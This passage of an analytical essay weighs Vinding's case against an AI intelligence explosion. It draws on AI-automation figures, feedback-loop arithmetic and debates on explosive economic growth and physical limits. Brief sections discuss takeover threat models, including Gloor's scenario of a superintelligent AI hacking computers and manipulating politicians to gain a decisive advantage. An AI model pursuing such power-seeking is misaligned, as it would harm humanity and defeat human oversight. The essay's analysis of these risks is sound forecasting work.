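Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent. If that 26 percent took no time at all and the rest went no faster, the formula would give an overall speed-up of only 1.35 times.

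Building a leading model also takes more than writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) divides the work into engineering and research, and AI has improved at both. In a comparison of decisions about what to do next in a research project, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.

The measured gains from AI are smaller when the measure is closer to overall AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress in this way would take a gain about ten times larger than the one it observed. We would expect this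 if something other than programming determines the pace of progress, although the fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high.

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes Anthropic's estimate. Its author guesses that the pace of progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast, whereas Anthropic's statement implies they would have to work roughly forty times as fast. A small difference in assumptions can produce this gap. In the formula above, if researchers' work accounts for about 63 percent of the time, a fivefold gain doubles the pace, but if it accounts for about 51 percent, doubling the pace takes a fortyfold gain.

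Cunningham and colleagues calculate how useful AI must be before progress accelerates without more staff or more compute. They multiply three quantities:

- the growth in algorithmic efficiency that comes from growth in research effort, which they take to be about one for one;
- the extra research effort that each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index brings;
- the index points gained each time algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, which they put at 6.5.

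Progress accelerates on its own if the product is above 1, so each index point must add at least 15 percent to research effort. Anthropic's models gained 16 points from February 2025 to the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if productivity really rose fourfold over that period, the gain was 9 percent a point, compounded. Reaching 15 percent would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

At 9 percent, the product is about 0.56. It plays much the same role as Yudkowsky's k, and a loop of that strength would increase an initial gain to a little more than double its size and then die out. The calculation is rough, and averaging over the whole period hides how much more useful the latest models are. The economists think the return has been rising and don't rule out that it will soon cross the threshold.

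The timing of the recent speed-up also suggests that this loop did not cause it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the faster growth of its index to April 2024, when AI still wrote very little of the code at Anthropic. The jump in capabilities with the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a better candidate for an effect of the loop. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's own version of the index then rose either 1.9 or 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the new trend starts. But Mythos Preview may have been a larger model than its predecessors, in which case the jump could be temporary. Naam, the source of the Intel example, rescaled the score to match public results and got a smaller jump.

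Vinding's third premise has held up well in one respect, because AI companies do compete for hardware. In 2024 OpenAI spent about 10 percent of its research and development compute on final training runs and the rest on experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Experiments and AIs that do research now draw on the same chips, much as Vinding argued in reply to Gloor.

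Supplies are also tight outside the companies. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues name electric power as another possible limit. These shortages raise costs and may slow construction, but they haven't yet stopped the compute behind leading models from growing about fivefold a year.

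### One system or many

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. Vinding (2022), in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, says they mainly disagreed about whether growth would be centralized in one system or distributed over many. He agrees with Hanson that distributed growth is "considerably more likely". He points out that fast development need not be concentrated, because a whole economy of machines could grow fast together. His claim about distribution could therefore hold even if he is wrong about speed.

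One reason Vinding gives is that a single system would need the knowledge of everyone else. Much of the knowledge that keeps an economy running, from which knob to turn on an oil rig to how to read a face, exists only as habit and skill. In *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, a review of *Reflections on Intelligence*, Sotala (2017) called this the most eloquent and compelling version of the case he had found. But he thought such knowledge was largely pattern recognition, at which AI was rapidly improving. DeepMind's software had just made power use at Google's already heavily optimized data centers 15 percent more efficient. Sotala expected businesses to add sensors and reorganize around AI until little of the old know-how mattered.

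He suggested that AI systems might then take off as a group. At first they would gain most by trading with people. But a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a human would experience an hour of a person's work as a wait of a month and a half, so the systems would come to deal mainly with each other. Vinding would then be right that no single system breaks away, but humanity would still fall behind. A commenter replied that slow manufacturing and transport would at least rule out a takeoff in minutes or days, and might stretch it over decades.

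Gloor argues that a superintelligent AI could make money, hack computers and manipulate politicians until it had a decisive advantage over all competitors. Vinding finds it unlikely that one team's system would be much more capable across the board than those of rival teams, let alone the rest of the economy combined. He doesn't think Gloor's reasoning justifies a probability above about one in a thousand that an AI will improve itself until it can overpower civilization.

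So far the leading developers have stayed close together. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index. That was five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, or about four months ahead at the recent trend of 14 points a year. Eight days later Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2. Chan and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that models whose weights anyone can download were about four months behind the best closed models in May 2026.

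Public scores probably understate the gaps, because developers use their newest systems internally before they release them. Computing power is also much less evenly spread than know-how. Only a few companies could run millions of copies of a model, even one that anyone can download. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens, or pieces of text, a day. A day of research takes a model about 500,000 tokens, so once models reach expert level, those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if the models need as much computing power to run as today's do.

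A small lead could also grow if progress accelerated. Suppose two developers follow the 17-month path calculated above, one of them four months behind. The leader's software is almost twice as good as the follower's at the start and more than twenty times as good by the end, although the follower is still only four months behind. Speed and concentration are therefore less independent than Vinding suggests. How much the lead would matter depends on what the leader could do in four months, which is too short to build factories but might be long enough to break into computer systems.

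The local takeoff hypothesis remains largely untested. It concerns AI that can do nearly all of AI research, but in August 2026 Anthropic's models did about a quarter of the company's research and development work with only light supervision. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't predict that a system at that stage would pull far ahead of its competitors, so the close race between developers is evidence only against the idea that partial automation is enough for a takeoff. Chan and colleagues tentatively extrapolate that AI will be able to complete research projects that take several months by mid-2028. Even then, outsiders would struggle to judge the result unless companies disclosed how they divide their spending among people, experiments and AI researchers.

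## Whether AI would make the economy explode

Vinding cares less about whether AI companies automate their own research than about how that would affect the rest of the economy. An explosion of Intelligence 2 would have to appear as an explosion of output, which economists can measure. Vinding thinks the measurements point towards slower growth.

However, an AI system could break into computer networks without raising GDP. The economic evidence is therefore more useful for judging how fast the world as a whole will change than for judging whether one system could seize power.

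### How fast is explosive?

People who argue about explosive growth often have very different speeds in mind. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined it as growth of at least 30 percent a year in the world economy, which would double the economy about every 2.6 years. He put the chance of such growth before 2100 at more than 10 percent. He put the chance of a slowdown, with the economy doubling only every 50 years or so, at 25 percent or more, with an unstable central estimate of about 40 percent.

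Vinding points out that 30 percent is far closer to today's growth than to the speeds people near Model 1 expect. In the 2022 essay, he gives a less than 20 percent chance that self-improving AI will make the economy double in under a year. In a passage that Vinding (2017) quotes in *The future of growth*, Hanson predicts much faster growth, with a new era beginning within about seventy years in which wealth doubles every seven to sixteen days.

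| Growth per year | Time to double | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 23 years | The world economy in the 2010s |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | Davidson's threshold |
| 100 percent | 1 year | The threshold in Vinding's 20 percent estimate |
| 1,000 percent | 3.5 months | Vinding's doubts are strongest above this rate |
| 6,300 percent | 2 months | Vinding's example of an extreme explosion |

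Davidson's and Vinding's estimates are compatible. Growth of 40 percent a year would be an explosion by Davidson's definition but well short of the doubling within a year that Vinding thinks unlikely.

### Three doublings and slower growth

World output grew by more than 5 percent a year on average in the 1960s and by about 3 percent in the 2010s. Vinding finds this slowdown striking because output doubled about three times in between. Earlier in history, three doublings had always brought faster growth. For example, the economy doubled roughly three times between 600 BC and 1715, and the Industrial Revolution followed.

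Estimates of output in antiquity are very rough, but the long acceleration is hard to doubt. The economist Lant Pritchett argued in 1997 that incomes can't have grown at modern rates for long before 1870, because people further back would have been too poor to survive. If income per person had risen 2 percent a year for the two centuries before 1870, people in 1670 would have lived on about a fiftieth of what people had in 1870.

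The recent slowdown counts most directly against forecasts that extend the acceleration into the future. David Roodman of Open Philanthropy fitted a model to thousands of years of world output and found that it projected infinite output this century. Vinding replies that the fit has been getting worse. Growth between 1600 and 1970 was almost always near the top of the range Roodman's model predicted, but growth from 1980 to 2019 was always near the bottom.

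In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers what would follow if better data undermined Roodman's curve. He guesses that a good replacement would still imply a good chance of explosive growth this century. In a debate with Vinding, he said that based on economic trends alone, he would put the chance of an explosion this century at perhaps 5 to 10 percent. His overall estimate was above 50 percent because of separate arguments about AI, which the slowdown doesn't affect.

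Whether AI would make the economy explode depends a good deal on why growth slowed. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke when families grew richer and began to have fewer children. World population growth fell from about 2 percent a year in the 1960s to a little over 1 percent in the 2010s, which accounts for somewhat under half of the fall in economic growth. If AI workers could make up for the slower population growth, the loop might start again.

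Population can't explain the rest of the slowdown. Vinding notes that in the United States, growth in total factor productivity (the output from a given amount of labour and capital) has gradually fallen for decades, while the number of researchers has risen sharply. Ideas seem to be getting harder to find, so a larger AI workforce would have to overcome that trend as well.

### Energy and physical limits

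Economic output and energy use have risen closely together. Vinding infers that the economy is unlikely to explode unless energy production does too, and growth in energy production has also slowed. Software can't generate electricity, so AI would first have to set off a boom in building power stations, solar panels and the factories that make them.

Physics also limits how far such a boom could go. Vinding cites a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, which assumes energy use grows 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold a century. At that rate, energy use would rise roughly 3,000-fold in less than 350 years, and solar panels would have to cover all of Earth's land to supply it. If energy use kept pace with output, growth of 30 percent a year would reach that point in about 30 years, and an economy that doubled every two months would reach it in just under two years. Such limits suggest that the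 most extreme explosions would be very short-lived, but they leave room for decades of growth at Davidson's threshold.

Vinding adds that many technologies have little room left to improve. Electric motors and pumps are already about 90 percent efficient. The best solar cells have become more than 40 times as efficient since the late 1800s and now convert more than 40 percent of the light that reaches them, so their output can at most roughly double. Signals already cross the Earth at the speed of light. Vinding draws on the economist Robert Gordon, who argues that many of the great innovations between 1870 and 1970 could happen only once.

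One reader called Vinding's examples "seriously cherry picked", and Vinding answered that he hadn't meant them to represent all technologies. Some other technologies still have much room to improve. When it is 10°C colder outside than inside, a heat pump could in theory deliver about 30 units of heat per unit of electricity, but current ones deliver about four. A typical field turns around 0.1 percent of the sunlight it receives into food. Vinding's examples do show that some of the gains behind past growth can't recur, but it would take a much broader survey to show that too few other gains remain.

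### Workers that factories can make

The longest challenge, in the comments under the 2022 essay, began with the suggestion that growth could explode even if Model 2 is right about bottlenecks. In *All of Rohin Shah's Comments + Replies*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explains how this could happen. People are still the best at many tasks that growth depends on, but their numbers grow slowly because training a new worker takes about 20 years and nobody can invest in having more people born and collect the returns. Once AI and robots match people at those tasks, factories could produce new skilled workers in days.

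Vinding had objected that chips were nearing their physical limits. Shah thought this mattered little, because he imagined many more chips, from many more mines and factories, running much better software. Vinding doubted that anything would drive such a build-out. The number of industrial robots, for example, was growing about 12 percent a year, and he saw no reason for that to change drastically.

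Shah answered that past growth rates are misleading when a new technology is about to overtake an old one. In a hypothetical case, the old technology improves 5 percent a year and its use grows 10 percent a year. The new one improves 20 percent a year but starts out half as good, so few people use it. It will catch up after about five years, and its use can then grow much faster than one would predict from either technology's past sales. Shah compared this to forecasting personal computer sales in 1975 from the number already sold, which would have been a poor guide.

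Vinding replied that there need not be such a jump if machines overtake people one task at a time and businesses adopt them at the same pace. Machines have been overtaking people in this way for decades, in lifting and chipmaking as well as calculation, while the world economy's growth rate fell by almost half.

Sales of AI have since looked more like Shah's picture. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The growth of ordinary office software would not have suggested a twelvefold rise. But this is evidence about cognitive work sold over the internet, while Vinding's main bottlenecks are in mines, factories and power supply, where a better product can't reach millions of customers overnight.

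Both sides conceded a good deal. Shah accepted that declining growth rates are significant evidence for Vinding's view. He also agreed that more hardware alone wouldn't make growth explode. That would also take a stream of new ideas, which he expected better AI software to supply. He first called the decline in innovations per person the strongest challenge to his position, but later decided that a large enough AI population could make up for it.

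Vinding agreed that machines will at some point match people at the tasks Shah had in mind. He called the idea that AI could turn money into researchers "by far the most plausible conjecture" about how growth could explode. He also accepted Shah's doubts about a chart of falling innovation per person, which relied on Isaac Asimov's 1993 history of science and might have missed recent discoveries. He didn't deny that the economy could become vastly larger. He noted that even at 12 percent growth a year, factories would eventually make more robots in one year than the world had made in all of history up to 20 years before.

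### When more machines speed up growth

A small model makes the remaining disagreement precise. Let K be everything that investment can multiply, from factories to AI workers, and let A be the level of technology. Suppose output is proportional to A × K^(1−θ), where θ is the share of production that depends on things investment can't multiply, such as land or human labour. Suppose also that a larger K produces more ideas, so that A is proportional to K^γ. If people reinvest a fixed share of output, the growth rate of K is proportional to K^(γ−θ).

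Growth therefore speeds up when γ is larger than θ and slows down when γ is smaller. If γ is 0.3 and θ is 0.1, each doubling of K raises its growth rate by about 15 percent. If the two values are swapped, each doubling lowers it by about 13 percent. γ falls when ideas become harder to find, and Vinding's physical bottlenecks increase θ.

Labour earns more than half of all income in most rich countries, so θ is large as long as production needs people. θ falls steeply only if machines can replace nearly all people in production. Proponents therefore expect growth to take off after broad automation rather than rise in proportion to the tasks AI learns.

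Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), using a threshold close to Davidson's. They gave three reasons to expect explosive growth: AI workers could restore the old feedback loop between output and ideas, their number could grow quickly, and rapid automation could itself raise output enormously in a short time. They also considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence was not yet justified. They left some questions open, including physical bottlenecks.

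In the April 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion and expected AI with general human abilities to take another three decades. They share Vinding's doubts about AI rapidly improving on its own, but still take the possibility of a growth explosion seriously.

### The forecast for 2027

Vinding made one near-term economic forecast. In the appendix of March 2023, he gave a less than 10 percent chance that either American or world GDP would more than double by 2027, and he kept this estimate in the September 2024 revision. Doubling in the four years from 2023 requires growth of about 19 percent a year.

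Nothing like that has happened. In its *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025, the International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.3 percent in 2024 and forecast 3.2 percent for 2025 and 3.1 percent for 2026. For the United States, the figures were 2.8, 2.0 and 2.1 percent. Even if those forecasts were off by several points, either economy would have to grow by well over 50 percent in 2027 alone to double in time. Vinding's forecast is therefore almost certain to come true, but it was also a safe one, since Davidson's estimate runs to 2100 and Hanson allowed about seventy years.

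AI companies are still a tiny part of the economy. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue annualizes to $68 billion, and Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) puts OpenAI's annual revenue at about $50 billion. Together that is about 0.1 percent of world output, which the IMF put at roughly $117 trillion for 2025. Even if all of that revenue were new this year, it would add only a tenth of a percentage point to world growth. Spending on building AI computing capacity is nearly $1 trillion a year, which is still less than 1 percent of output.

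Electricity use shows a similar pattern. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centers of all kinds used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and projects that their consumption will more than double by 2030. This small sector would then be growing by about 15 percent a year, which is half of Davidson's threshold for the entire economy.

Some forecasters extend the revenue curve instead. One of them continued it until AI revenue made up most of the world economy, which gave a date in the early 2030s, though he trusted this less than his more detailed model. Combined AI revenue would have to rise about 1,000-fold. That would take under three years at the twelvefold pace of Anthropic's past year, but about four and a half at the company's more recent rate of 47 percent a quarter. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* calls extrapolation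 without a causal explanation "mysticism", and recalls a joke chart in The Economist that projected when the first 14-bladed razor would arrive. The same objection applies to extending the slowdown since the 1960s, though Vinding at least proposes physical limits and scarcer ideas as its causes.

Growth is near 3 percent in 2026, as Vinding expected, but most people who predict an explosion expected that too. Suppose someone gave a 30 percent chance to an explosion this century and, if one was coming, a 5 percent chance that it would be visible by now. Seeing none should lower their estimate only to about 29 percent. Ordinary growth would be much stronger evidence for Vinding if it continued for years after AI and robots could do nearly every job, including building more chips, robots and power stations.
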